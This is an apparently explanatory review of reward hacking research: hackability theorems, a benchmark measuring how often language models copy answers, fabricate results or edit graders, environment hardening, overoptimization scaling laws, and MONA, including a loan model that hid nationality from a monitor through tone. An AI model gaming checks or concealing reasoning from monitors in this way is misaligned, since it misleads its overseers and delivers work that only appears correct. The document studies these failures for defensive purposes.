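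A reward function is trivial on a set of policies Π if every policy in Π earns the same average reward under it, and two reward functions are equivalent if they rank all the policies in the same order. An open set that contains a policy also contains every policy whose probabilities are only slightly different. Visit counts measure how often a policy takes each action in each situation, and they are collinear if they lie on one straight line.

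The proof relies on average reward being a weighted sum of visit counts. Each reward function therefore defines a direction in the space of visit counts, and a policy earns more the further it lies in that direction. If two reward functions have different directions, some small step increases one reward and decreases the other. An open set has room for small steps in every direction, so it always includes such a step. A finite set includes only some steps, so a proxy can be safe if none of them raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward.

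Removing an action can help much more than removing coin tosses. Suppose the broom can no longer fill the cauldron halfway, perhaps because its only bucket is as big as the cauldron, but it can still toss a coin with any bias. If it fills the cauldron with probability *p*, the crude gauge reads *p* on average and the value to Mickey is 3*p*. Both increase with *p*, so the gauge now ranks infinitely many policies correctly, even though Mickey's objective hasn't changed.

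This worked because the gauge ranked all the remaining outcomes correctly. But a tokamak controller that loses a few coils can still vary the voltages on the others continuously, in many directions at once. Removing the coils blocks a known exploit, but by the first theorem, the reward remains hackable unless it ranks all the remaining policies exactly as the operators would.

The definition is also very strict. A proxy fails if it puts a single pair of policies in the wrong order, even if the loss is tiny and no realistic search would find the pair. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* applies the definition in one proof to a set of two policies, a trained policy and a reference policy. The proxy then has to get only one comparison right, which is much easier than ranking everything the system might do and closer to the choice a developer faces before a release.

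A system can also exploit errors in its model of the world, as a fusion controller might exploit a flaw in its simulator. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves a similar impossibility result for that case, but its theory has no equivalent of the guarantee for finite sets.

### The Reward Hacking Benchmark

These theorems establish that exploits exist but don't show how often a real system will use them. Thaman's benchmark measures this for 13 language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Each model could run commands and Python code, and read and write files, on a computer without network access. The tasks came in four families: building a data-processing pipeline, investigating server logs, making a program faster, and reconstructing a dataset from scattered files. A model could get a step alone or in a chain of up to seven, in which later steps used earlier results.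 The general instructions told the model to complete the task and did not mention cheating or monitoring.

Every task had an honest solution, but there were also shortcuts. Some models copied answers from files that happened to be stored near the task. Others made up intermediate results, changed the code that measured their performance, or wrote output that would pass only a superficial check. Thaman scored exploits separately from correctness, so a run with the right answer could still count as an exploit. Fixed rules identified exploits from a log of everything the model did. A manual check confirmed exploits in 47 of 50 flagged runs and found none in 50 unflagged runs.

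Each step also had a hard version with up to ten times as much data, tighter time and memory limits, and more hidden checks, but the same available shortcuts.

| Model | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.6% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.8% | 3.6% |
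| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o1 | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3-mini | 7.1% | 13.8% |
| o4-mini | 8.4% | 15.2% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

All of these models could take the same actions, so the differences between them must come from something else. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero are the most useful comparison because they share an architecture and the same initial training on text. DeepSeek then trained V3 mostly on examples of good answers, and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone. V3 exploited 0.6 percent of tasks and R1-Zero 13.9 percent, with a similar gap in all four task families. Among models from other companies, rates were also higher where reinforcement learning played a larger part. Thaman treats this as strong evidence of an association but not proof of a cause, because the two DeepSeek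 models differ in all of their later training, not just one part of it.

The hard tasks offered the same actions and shortcuts as the standard ones, but every model's exploit rate rose. Successful honest solutions took a median of 23 tool calls, up from 12 on the standard tasks. Thaman concludes that models turn to exploits when honest work becomes complicated compared with the shortcut. The increases for the two Claude 4.5 models are too small to be statistically significant individually, but an increase in all 13 models is very unlikely to be chance. Similarly, Roth and colleagues found that most models hacked more when given fewer guesses in Wordle or more disks in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. A low exploit rate on easy tasks is therefore weak evidence that a model won't use an available exploit.

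### Hardening the environment

Thaman then made the environment harder to exploit in four ways, first separately and then together:

| Change | Exploit rate |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Reduced file access | 4.1% |
| Random names or codes in intermediate files | 5.2% |
| Verification of each step | 4.4% |
| Protected grader and strict checking of output | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

These figures are averages over all models and tasks. They come from a different mix of runs than the standard-task column above, whose simple average is 4.6 percent.

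Reducing file access is the only fairly clean test of changing the available actions. It left the model with the inputs for the current step, a results folder and some scratch space. Verifying each step and strictly checking output both change the evaluator. Random codes make it harder to fake a result that the evaluator will accept. Protecting the grader is a mixed case because it stops models from editing the grading files but is combined with the stricter checking.

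Reducing file access cut the exploit rate by 37 percent, a drop of 2.4 percentage points from 6.5 percent. Part of this drop follows directly from the design, since a model can't copy an answer from a file that isn't there. But copying from nearby files and similar leaks made up only 24 percent of all exploits. If the same share applied here, eliminating them would have lowered the rate by only about 1.6 points. The restriction therefore probably blocked other exploits too, such as those that began with reading the program that checked the results.

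These models often didn't replace a blocked shortcut with another one. A relentless optimizer would have, as Mickey's broom did when he limited how much it could move. In one of Thaman's examples, OpenAI's o3 had to find certain entries in a large log. It found a file of precomputed answers and copied them in two tool calls, where the honest method took about eight. When it couldn't reach that file, it used the honest method. Task success for the four changes combined barely moved, from 83.2 to 82.8 percent, so the models had been able to do most of the work honestly all along.

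The four changes also complemented each other. If each had independently removed its own percentage of exploits, about 1.3 percent of runs would still have contained an exploit, but the measured rate was 0.8 percent. This suggests that a designer can both restrict actions and improve the evaluator, and would lose a lot by doing only one. Thaman warns that more capable models may find subtler exploits, so the same measures could become less effective.

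### Why longer chains had more exploits

Exploit rates also depended on the length of the chain. They were low for chains of one or two steps, rose moderately up to four, jumped at five, and then leveled off or fell slightly. The added opportunities from more steps would alone produce a gradual rise, so they don't fully explain the jump at five.

Thaman attributes the jump to the structure of the tasks. In the first four steps, a model can check most of its own work, for example by counting records or comparing a file with the required format. The fifth step is the first that the grader judges against something the model can't see, such as hidden data or a memory limit that only the grader measures. A model that can't tell whether honest work will pass has a stronger incentive to take a shortcut. The jump appeared in all four task families, as we would expect if this explanation were right.

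The evidence for the explanation is thin. Each model attempted five chains of each length, so the 13 models made 65 attempts at length five. The average exploit rate of 8.1 percent means that only about five of those attempts involved an exploit. The hidden checks also always came at the same point, so their effect is hard to separate from that of length. Chains of smaller, simpler tasks showed the same general trend, with a rate of 2.3 percent at length five, so length probably matters somewhat too. Moving the hidden check to the third step would be a good test, because the jump should move with it if Thaman is right.

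The explanation also suggests a drawback to hiding the evaluator. A model that can't read the tests can't copy answers from them or write a program that works only for those tests, but it also can't use them to check an honest solution. That could make exploits more likely. In this benchmark, the combined hardening reduced exploits far more than any such side effect increased them.

### Forbidding an exploit or removing it

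Designers could also tell a system not to cheat, which narrows the instruction but leaves the available actions unchanged. ImpossibleBench, a 2025 benchmark by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, varied both the wording of the instruction and the model's access to the tests. Its programming tasks have tests that no honest solution can pass, so every passing solution is an exploit and cheating is easy to identify. Thaman cites it among earlier work showing that stronger evaluators and limits on access can reduce exploitation. Blocking the exploit in these tasks can lead only to an honest failure, whereas in ordinary work an honest solution may exist and blocking the exploit can lead to a correct result, as it did with o3 and the log.

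Roth and colleagues tested how the wording of instructions affected hacking in five models playing Wordle, the Tower of Hanoi and a sliding-tile puzzle. The models could win each game honestly, but they also had file tools, and the researchers had planted exploits. One version of the instructions gave only the rules of the game, another told the model to follow the rules, and a third explicitly prohibited hacking and unintended behavior. All five models hacked less with each stricter wording, but hacking did not disappear even under the explicit prohibition. Raising the stakes made little difference, though Claude and Gemini hacked less when the instructions said that the model's existence depended on winning.

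Removing the file tools would prevent every exploit that needs them, on every model, including exploits nobody has thought of, but it would not stop a player from triggering a bug with ordinary moves. A prohibition on "unintended behavior" covers that bug and anything else the designers failed to foresee, but only if the model recognizes the behavior as unintended and obeys. A model may not recognize it. In Thaman's benchmark, models that displayed their reasoning explicitly justified 72 percent of their exploits, typically by saying that the shortcut was more efficient or that time was short. The general instructions had not ruled out these shortcuts.

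### Shortcuts during training

An exploit can do more damage if it is available while a model is still learning. In *MACO-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models on programming and office tasks. In one programming environment, copies of the finished code were still on the computer, for example in old build folders. During an early run, models copied this code in 12.33 percent of all attempts and in 42.84 percent of the attempts that earned a reward. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earned a reward, so a large part of the training reinforced finding and copying the answer. The team removed the copies and protected the test files from changes.

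In the office tasks, Zhang and colleagues had to repair the scoring instead. An AI grader was giving high rewards to runs full of malformed commands, and eventually the model could hardly use its tools. They restarted from an earlier version and deducted 0.1 points for each malformed command, but performance deteriorated again. They then restarted with shorter runs, and training collapsed a third time. Finally, they ended each run with zero reward at the first malformed command, and training stayed stable for the remaining 100 steps. They had kept the earlier repairs, so the last one may not fully explain the improvement. But the 0.1 deduction was clearly too small on its own, like the light penalty on strain in the tokamak example.

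### Programs and lists of points

The kind of output a system produces also affects what it can do. FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system, used a language model to search for new mathematical results. One problem asked for the largest possible set of points in a high-dimensional grid with no three on a line. FunSearch wrote programs that ranked the points, rather than listing a set directly, and the researchers used each ranking to build a set and measure its size.

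Alex Novikov, one of the researchers, told Dharna and colleagues that asking a language model for code and then running it seemed "particularly prone to reward hacking", probably more than asking for more restricted objects. The team saw programs that changed their own inputs or returned the wrong type of number to confuse the scoring. FunSearch also found where the computer stored a correct answer for comparison and altered it to make the task easier, which would be impossible with a list of points because a list can't change the computer's memory.

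People could read the programs and learn why a solution worked, which a list would not have allowed. The researchers noticed a symmetry in some of the best solutions and restricted FunSearch to sets with that symmetry. This left far fewer solutions within reach, but FunSearch quickly found much larger point sets than before, which led to the biggest improvement in the problem's lower bound in 20 years. The restriction helped because good solutions did have the symmetry, which the team had discovered only by studying the wider search's results.

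## How stronger search finds what weaker search missed

FunSearch improved when its researchers narrowed the search. More often, developers get better results by generating more candidates, training for longer or giving the system better hints about where to look. Searching harder in these ways can change the selected solution from harmless to harmful, even if the objective and the available actions stay the same.

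Suppose one plan in 10,000 jams Mickey's float gauge, and a jammed gauge gives the highest score. A broom that considers ten plans will almost never find such a plan, but one that considers 100,000 almost certainly will, and it will then choose it. Mickey could test the first broom a hundred times and learn very little about how the second will behave.

### The optimizer's curse

Strong search causes a milder problem even when no option exploits a flaw in the objective. In *The optimizer's curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) studied analysts who estimate the value of several alternatives and recommend the one with the highest estimate. Each estimate may be right on average, but the highest one tends to be too high, because an option is more likely to be chosen if its value was overestimated.

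In an example from Smith and Winkler, three options all have a true value of zero, and each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so whoever picks that option should expect it to be worth 0.85 less than estimated.

With *n* equally good options and independent normal errors of standard deviation *s*, the expected disappointment is *s* times the average largest value among *n* draws from a standard normal distribution:

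| Options | Average amount by which the score overrates the winner |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85*s* |
| 10 | 1.5*s* |
| 1,000 | 3.2*s* |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9*s* |

The growth is slow because large errors are very rare in a normal distribution. The chance of an error above *x* standard deviations shrinks roughly like e^(−*x*²/2), so the largest error among *n* options is near the *x* where *n* × e^(−*x*²/2) = 1. Solving for *x* gives √(2 ln *n*), a curve that is somewhat too high for small *n* but has the right shape.

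When every option is equally good, the choice does no harm. If the options differ, searching more of them helps. Suppose each option's score is its true value plus an error, both normal with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. On average, an option's true value is then half its score. The best of 10 options scores about 2.2 and has a true value of 1.1, while the best of 1,000 scores about 4.6 and has a true value of 2.3. The true value roughly doubles, as does the disappointment, which is the gap between score and true value. Disappointment shrinks when the true values lie further apart, a pattern that still held after Smith and Winkler corrected their simulated numbers in 2007.

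Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting each estimate with Bayesian methods, which pull it toward what the analyst expected beforehand. If all estimates are equally noisy and start from the same expectation, this lowers the winner's estimate but doesn't change the winner. It can change the winner when some estimates are noisier than others. In the example above, a plan that scores 3 with an error variance of 1 has an expected value of 1.5, while a plan that scores 2.5 with an error variance of 0.25 has an expected value of 2 and is the better choice.

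### Rare errors and related options

The results are much worse if errors have heavy tails, meaning that extreme errors are far more common than under a normal distribution. Suppose every error is at least 1 point and exceeds *x* points with probability 1/*x*². The score then overrates the best of 10 equally good options by about 6 points, the best of 1,000 by 56 and the best of a million by 1,772. If the options differ in true value, but those values are normally distributed and unrelated to the errors, a very strong search selects almost entirely for error, so the winner is worth about as much as an option picked at random.

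Search does active harm only when the options with the largest errors are also bad, as with the jammed gauge. Suppose the gauge scores ordinary plans correctly, and their true values are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One plan in 10,000 jams the gauge and so gets the top score, but its true value is −10.

| Plans considered | Chance that a jamming plan is among them | Average true value of the selected plan |
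|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1% | 2.4 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 63% | −4.9 |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | −10.0 |

At each step, Mickey changes only the number of plans the broom considers. The selected plan's score goes up every time, but its true value rises at first and then collapses.

Errors that the options share matter less, because an error that raises every score equally doesn't affect which option wins. If errors are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.75 between every pair of options, the winner's expected overrating is half what it would be with independent errors. The curse is therefore weaker for a thousand variations on one plan than for a thousand unrelated plans. But this holds only if the search draws its candidates independently of earlier results. Reinforcement learning builds on whatever scored well before. If similar plans have similar errors,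 such a search can start from a slightly overrated plan and move step by step to a badly overrated one.

### Measuring over-optimization

Developers of language models often train a reward model to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, then optimize another model's answers against the reward model's score. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens as this optimization gets stronger. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They had this "gold" model label pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy models on the labels.

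Gao and colleagues optimized answers against the proxies in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-*n*, in which a model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. Both times, the gold score first rose and then fell. The curves fitted these formulas:

*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*) for best-of-*n*

*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β ln *d*) for reinforcement learning

Here *R* is the gain in gold score, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy and the method. The distance *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the optimized answers have moved from the original model's. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = α/(2β), and further search lowers the gold score.

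For best-of-*n*, the KL divergence is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, and *d* is its square root. Gao and colleagues chose their formula from data up to *n* = 1,000 and tested its prediction up to *n* = 60,000. Sampling sixty times as many answers raised *d* only from about 2.4 to 3.2, so best-of-*n* is an inefficient way to reach large values of *d*. Reinforcement learning can move much further from the original model, but it also has to move further to over-optimize by the same amount.

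Gao and colleagues show that independent normal errors could not have caused the fall, because such errors make the gain smaller than the score indicates, but not negative. They mainly attribute the fall to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Larger proxies, and those trained on more data, did better. The experiment leaves out mistakes in human judgment because it treated the gold model's score as the truth.

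*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that train on preferences directly, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula also fitted the results for these methods, with GPT-4 as the judge, and correcting for answer length did not solve the problem. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still treats over-optimization as an important practical failure and advises developers to check the final system with fresh human judgments and adversarial prompts.

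The 2022 study had no clean rule for how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. They treat answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and prove that the average gain in true reward is at most

σ√(2 min{*K*, ln(1 + 2*pM*)}),

where *K* is the allowed KL divergence, *M* is the number of comparisons in the data and *p* is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The part that depends on *M* comes from the arithmetic behind the optimizer's curse. Each comparison involves two answers, so the data carry information about at most 2*M* of them, and even the best of 2*M* normal draws is only so good. Searching beyond those answers adds candidates that the data can't rank.

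Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (*M*). The best gold score attainable with each proxy closely followed √(ln *M*). For the smallest proxy, with noise-free labels, √(ln *M*) explained 99.2 percent of the variation, though plain ln *M* did almost as well at 99.0 percent. A straight line in *M* explained only 57 percent. Increasing *M* 500-fold raised √(ln *M*) only from 2.5 to 3.6.

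Their advice is to let *K* grow in step with ln(*pM*). For best-of-*n*, the number of candidates can then grow roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. A developer who increases the search a thousandfold with the same preference data is relying on the proxy to extrapolate to answers unlike any in its training data. One possible remedy is to keep the search near well-understood answers, commonly with a KL limit.

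### The hallucinated Oracle

In the reward-model experiments, search gradually found more outputs that the evaluator misjudged. Search can also find a single trick that nobody knew about, as it did in NetHack, a 1987 computer game set in a randomly generated dungeon. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) trained an agent to find the Oracle, a character who lives more than five levels down. The agent got 50 points for reaching the Oracle and nothing for getting closer, so exploring at random would give it almost nothing to learn from.

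Motif adds a second reward for apparent progress. The language model Llama 2 compared pairs of messages that appear during play, and a network trained on its choices learned to reward messages such as "The door opens." With both rewards, the agent completed the task in about 30 percent of games. No earlier method had made meaningful progress on it without human demonstrations.

But the agent almost never left the first level. It survived for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, a monster with a hallucinogenic corpse, then killed and ate it. A hallucinating player sees monsters as other characters. The agent found another monster, avoided attacking it and tried to stay alive until the monster looked like the Oracle. The scoring software checked only whether a nearby character appeared to be the Oracle, so it recorded a success.

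An agent trained on the task reward alone did not find this trick. Dharna and colleagues report that earlier algorithms in the same environment had also missed it, and that Klissarov's team suspected its method explored more deeply and so reached rarer parts of the game. The scoring was already flawed when weaker agents failed to exploit it, so their failure did not show that the task was sound.

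The NetHack result does not isolate the effect of search, because the second reward both helped the agent explore and was part of what it learned to maximize. Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", because the agent learned the trick only when the two rewards were combined. They had also changed the eating command, which had not worked for most items the agent carried, so some of the difference from earlier published systems could come from the available actions.

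A 2020 hide-and-seek experiment, which Dharna and colleagues recount, comes closer to changing only the search. Two teams learned by playing against each other in a simulated playground with movable boxes and ramps. Hiders learned to barricade themselves in, and seekers learned to use ramps to climb over the walls. Much later in training, seekers began to jump onto boxes and "surf" them to the hiders' shelter. The simulator allowed this because agents could push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground. If training had stopped when seekers learned to use ramps, it would not have revealed this flaw in the simulator.

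### Fireballs in a learned model of Doom

An agent can also find flaws in a simulator that another network has learned. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) used 10,000 games of random play to train a network to predict what would happen next in a level of the shooting game Doom, where monsters throw fireballs and the player tries to survive. A much smaller network, the controller, then learned to play entirely inside these predictions.

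In early experiments, the controller found ways of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing. When a fireball did begin to form, the controller could sometimes make it disappear by moving in a certain way, which is impossible in the real game. A simple controller with only 1,088 parameters could exploit the errors of a simulator with about 6 million. The search that trained it only had to try many controllers and keep those that survived longest. The controller could also read the simulator's internal state, which a player of the real game can't see.

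Ha and Schmidhuber made such tricks harder to find by adding randomness to the simulator, controlled by a setting called temperature. They then tested each controller in the real game. Scores are survival times, with a maximum of 2,100:

| Temperature | Score in the simulator | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
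| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play scored 210 in the real game, slightly better than the controller with the best simulated score. Stronger search explains at most part of the gap between that controller's simulated and real scores. At a temperature of 0.10, the simulated monsters never fired, whatever the controller did, so it had no reason to learn to dodge. The disappearing fireballs are better evidence of search finding an exploit, because they depended on particular movements. At 1.15, the simulator was harder than the real game, and the controller learned to dodge fireballs well enough to solve the level.

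### Finding an exploit and choosing it

Dharna and colleagues draw a strong conclusion from cases like these. If a system can achieve its goal by reaching outside its intended sandbox, they write, "it will do so". That follows for a system that examines every option and takes the one with the highest score, provided the exploit scores highest. For other systems there is a gap in the argument, which is easier to see as a product:

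P(exploit selected) = P(found) × P(chosen, once found).

Stronger search raises the chance of finding an exploit. If the exploit has the top score, best-of-*n* will always choose it, because it selects by score alone. A trained model's choice also depends on the preferences it learned in training.

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, argues that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the actions of a smarter-than-human system, even if they know its goal, because anyone who could would make the same decisions and so would be just as smart. But this argument concerns exact predictions of every action. A person may still be able to predict that a system will avoid a whole class of actions without knowing which of the others it will take. Yampolskiy notes that Deep Blue's developers couldn't foresee its chess moves but could predict that it would try to win.

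A 2022 Minecraft experiment, also described by Dharna and colleagues, shows how much earlier training can matter. OpenAI trained an agent to imitate human players, then improved it by reinforcement learning, with rewards for obtaining certain items. A glitch let the agent make an item appear in its inventory without crafting it. The agent couldn't use the item but was still rewarded for it. An agent that had imitated a broad range of human play learned to exploit the glitch and never made a wooden pickaxe. With the same game and reward, another version did not learn to exploit the glitch after imitating only the first few minutes of games, when people reliably craft basic tools.

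The exploit gave a small reward immediately, but real tools led to much larger rewards later. Dharna and colleagues suggest that an agent that often reaches those later rewards will abandon the exploit even after rediscovering it. Stronger search can therefore remove an exploit as well as uncover one, if legitimate solutions score higher in the long run. It does not offer this protection in the Oracle task, where a hallucinated Oracle gave exactly the same reward as a real one.

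The NetHack agent's behavior was also sensitive to small changes in its training. When Klissarov and colleagues reworded the instructions to Llama 2 without intending to change their meaning, the agent learned to go down the dungeon and look for the real Oracle, even though the learning algorithm and the task reward were the same. When they counted success only if the agent was not hallucinating, it could still solve the task, though less often. The agent could reach the intended solution in both cases.

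Gao and colleagues provide a different kind of counter-evidence. They optimized language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores, although they had expected the larger model to over-optimize sooner. The more capable model therefore did not put more pressure on the evaluator. Two sizes of an old model are weak evidence about current systems, and Gao and colleagues warn that models capable of deliberately manipulating the proxy might not follow this pattern.

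The large differences in exploit rates between language models with the same tools are consistent with this, but a model with a low rate may have either failed to find the exploits or found them and chosen not to use them. The drop in hacking under stricter instructions is more informative because the models kept the same tools and knowledge, so the drop probably largely reflects choice.

Just because a strong search can reach an exploit therefore doesn't mean the exploit will be selected, unless whatever makes the final choice prefers it. Training can prevent that preference, but it can also help create it, as when the models in *MACO-RL* earned rewards for copying finished code.

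A developer can also bring the exploit back by searching over the model's outputs. Suppose the model uses the exploit in only 1 percent of its runs, and the exploit gets the highest score. If the developer runs the model 100 times independently and keeps the highest-scoring result, the chance of getting the exploit is 63 percent. For that chance to fall to 1 percent, the model would have to use the exploit in only about one run in 10,000.

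## Limits on time, resources and side effects

In most of the examples so far, the score rewarded a result and put little or no penalty on how the system reached it. Under such a score, stronger search keeps finding stranger ways to score well. Drexler argues that stronger optimization can also make a system's behavior more limited, if the objective includes bounds and penalties.

### How costs could make strong optimization safer

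If an objective is bounded in space, time and scope, effects far away or long after the task add nothing to the score. A system whose goal is to translate one sentence gains nothing from owning more computers next week. AI safety researchers worry that agents with very different goals would all protect themselves and gather resources, because both help with almost any goal. Drexler answers that this worry applies to goals of indefinite scope and duration, and that for a bounded task such projects "would offer no net benefit".

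An effect that the objective neither rewards nor penalizes is left unconstrained. Drexler says only that such effects are "not actively optimized", not that they won't happen.

He therefore lowers the score for every unit of resources used and every off-task effect that matters to people, so better optimization should reduce both. A broom might spill ten liters because it never found a neater way to pour. If spills lower the score, a broom that searches harder can score higher by finding the neater way.

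An objective can also penalize computation. Working out an elaborate plan takes computation, and if the penalty is high enough, searching for the plan loses more than the plan could gain. Drexler notes that the penalty doesn't have to match the market price of computing, so a developer can set it high on purpose. During development, the same pressure should remove abilities that the task doesn't need. He writes that a race car can't carry a load of passengers, and in the same way, an efficient translation system will never plan a route for a vehicle.

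His best answer to Yudkowsky is that a penalty on effort, unlike a ban, applies even to plans that nobody has imagined.

Limiting time, resources and side effects requires much more than a narrow goal. "Fill the cauldron" is narrow, but it includes no deadline and no penalty for labor or damage. A penalty for effort could have stopped the broom that built copies of itself, but a deadline alone would not have. Drexler considers such limits and penalties natural for AI services. Competition will probably lead developers to economize on time and computing power, but it is less likely to lead them to penalize their systems for harming strangers.

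### When the cheapest plan is a cheat

Suppose a developer adds a cost term to the objective:

net score = benefit − 0.01 × cost

The benefit here is whatever the evaluator reports, and the system can choose among three plans:

| Plan | Benefit | Cost | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exotic plan | 1.00 | 40 | 0.60 |
| Honest plan | 0.95 | 5 | 0.90 |
| Shortcut that fools the evaluator | 0.97 | 1 | 0.96 |

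The exotic plan ranks first without the cost term. Adding the term moves it to last, as Drexler would predict, but the shortcut then ranks first instead of the honest plan.

No penalty on resource use can make the honest plan score highest, because the shortcut scores higher before the penalty and uses fewer resources. If each unit of resource use takes λ points off the score, the exotic plan scores highest only while λ is below 0.03/39, or about 0.0008. Above that, the shortcut scores highest, and its lead over the honest plan is 0.02 + 4λ, which grows with the penalty.

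A better evaluator can change this. If a check catches the shortcut one time in ten and then gives it a benefit of zero, the shortcut's expected net score falls to 0.863 and the honest plan scores highest. Catching it one time in sixteen would be just enough. The developer in this example also needs the cost term, because without it the exotic plan would again score highest, even with the check.

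Shortcuts often use little time and few resources because they skip the work. Dharna and colleagues point out that the Minecraft glitch gave the agent its reward without using up the materials for the item. A penalty for using materials would therefore have made the glitch even more attractive. Tighter limits on time and memory may also make a cheat more attractive, as on the hard tasks in Thaman's benchmark. Some cheats are laborious, though, and a penalty for each turn would have counted against the NetHack agent's long wait for its hallucinated Oracle.

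Drexler writes that a system that serves other systems might perform unknown tasks, but "those tasks will not be both costly and irrelevant to external objectives". This claim allows for unexpected tasks that use few resources, and for ones that use many but raise the score enough to justify their use.

### Training with a short horizon

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested a strict limit on which later effects count during training. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for the rewards that follow it, so a system can learn to set up a large reward several steps ahead. This makes multi-step reward hacking possible, in which the hack needs at least two steps to work.

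MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. It chooses each action *a* in situation *s* to maximize

*r*ᴵ(*s*, *a*) + *r*ᴬ(*s*, *a*),

where *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer has to judge whether the action looks like a good idea, without seeing how it turns out. The system can still learn long plans, but only by taking steps that the overseer can see the point of.

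Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. They gave both methods the same rewards, so the methods differed mainly in their horizon.

In the coding setting, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. A second model scored the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write easy tests. When the problem was to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and a program that returned its input unchanged. The reward included a small penalty for long code, which Farquhar and colleagues think probably strengthened this behavior, because returning a list takes less code than sorting it. The model trained with MONA sorted the list. Across ten runs of each method, MONA earned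 less measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

In the second setting, the model summarized a loan application without mentioning nationality, then accepted or rejected it based on the summary alone. In the artificial data, the applicant's cash flow predicted the rewarded decision 70 percent of the time, and nationality predicted it every time. A right decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

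Ordinary reinforcement learning achieved a reward above 0.4, although a monitor found almost no mention of nationality in the summaries. The model had learned to describe English applicants, who were labelled for rejection in the data, more negatively than Welsh ones, and then to decide based on the tone. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality on the applications, the model's reward fell sharply. MONA achieved a reward of roughly 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference.

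The monitor may have had little to do with the hiding. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but the model still conveyed nationality through tone. They suspect the model was reluctant to mention nationality even before training.

The third setting was a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earned 1 point for pushing a box into the hole, and the episode ended when the camera detected a box going in. The agent could push in both boxes and score twice if it first blocked the camera with one of them. It lost 0.01 points per step, but this penalty could not outweigh the point for the second box because an episode lasted at most 50 steps.

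Farquhar and colleagues varied the horizon from 1 step to 50. With a horizon of 1, the agent did not learn to block the camera, but blocking became more common as the horizon grew. When blocking the camera took more boxes, longer horizons were safe. But a developer who hasn't foreseen a trick won't know how many steps it takes, and would have to assume a low number.

MONA also worked on an agent that already used the trick at the start of training. The agent unlearned it, which suggests that the short horizon removes the incentive for the trick and doesn't just steer exploration away from it. But a long horizon doesn't always produce a hack. In an auction experiment, Farquhar and colleagues expected agents under ordinary reinforcement learning to share the wins at very low prices. The agents tried this and then went back to competitive bidding, as they did under MONA.

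### What a short horizon costs and what it misses

In the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that top players first thought was a blunder and later recognized as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues write that an agent trained with MONA would find such a move difficult or impossible to learn, because no overseer would have approved of it in advance. The agent would therefore miss some excellent strategies that people don't understand.

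The size of the loss depends on the overseer's estimates. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best possible policy if those estimates are ideal. If the estimates correctly describe how well an expert would do from each point onward, the system does at least as well as the expert. When the researchers added a lot of noise to the estimates in the camera setting, the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025 because they thought better monitoring was enough. They see it as a method for much more capable systems, whose cheating people might not be able to detect.

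A short horizon also doesn't prevent a hack that fits into one step. In the coding setting, the model could write a program that recognizes each test input and prints the expected answer. Developers therefore have to make each step small enough to evaluate, which gets harder as systems become able to do more in one step.

The approval also has to stay independent of results. In one version of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues passed each summary to a fixed copy of the model and based the approval on whether the copy's decision succeeded. The model being trained learned to influence the copy through the tone of its summaries, and nationality affected the decisions again.

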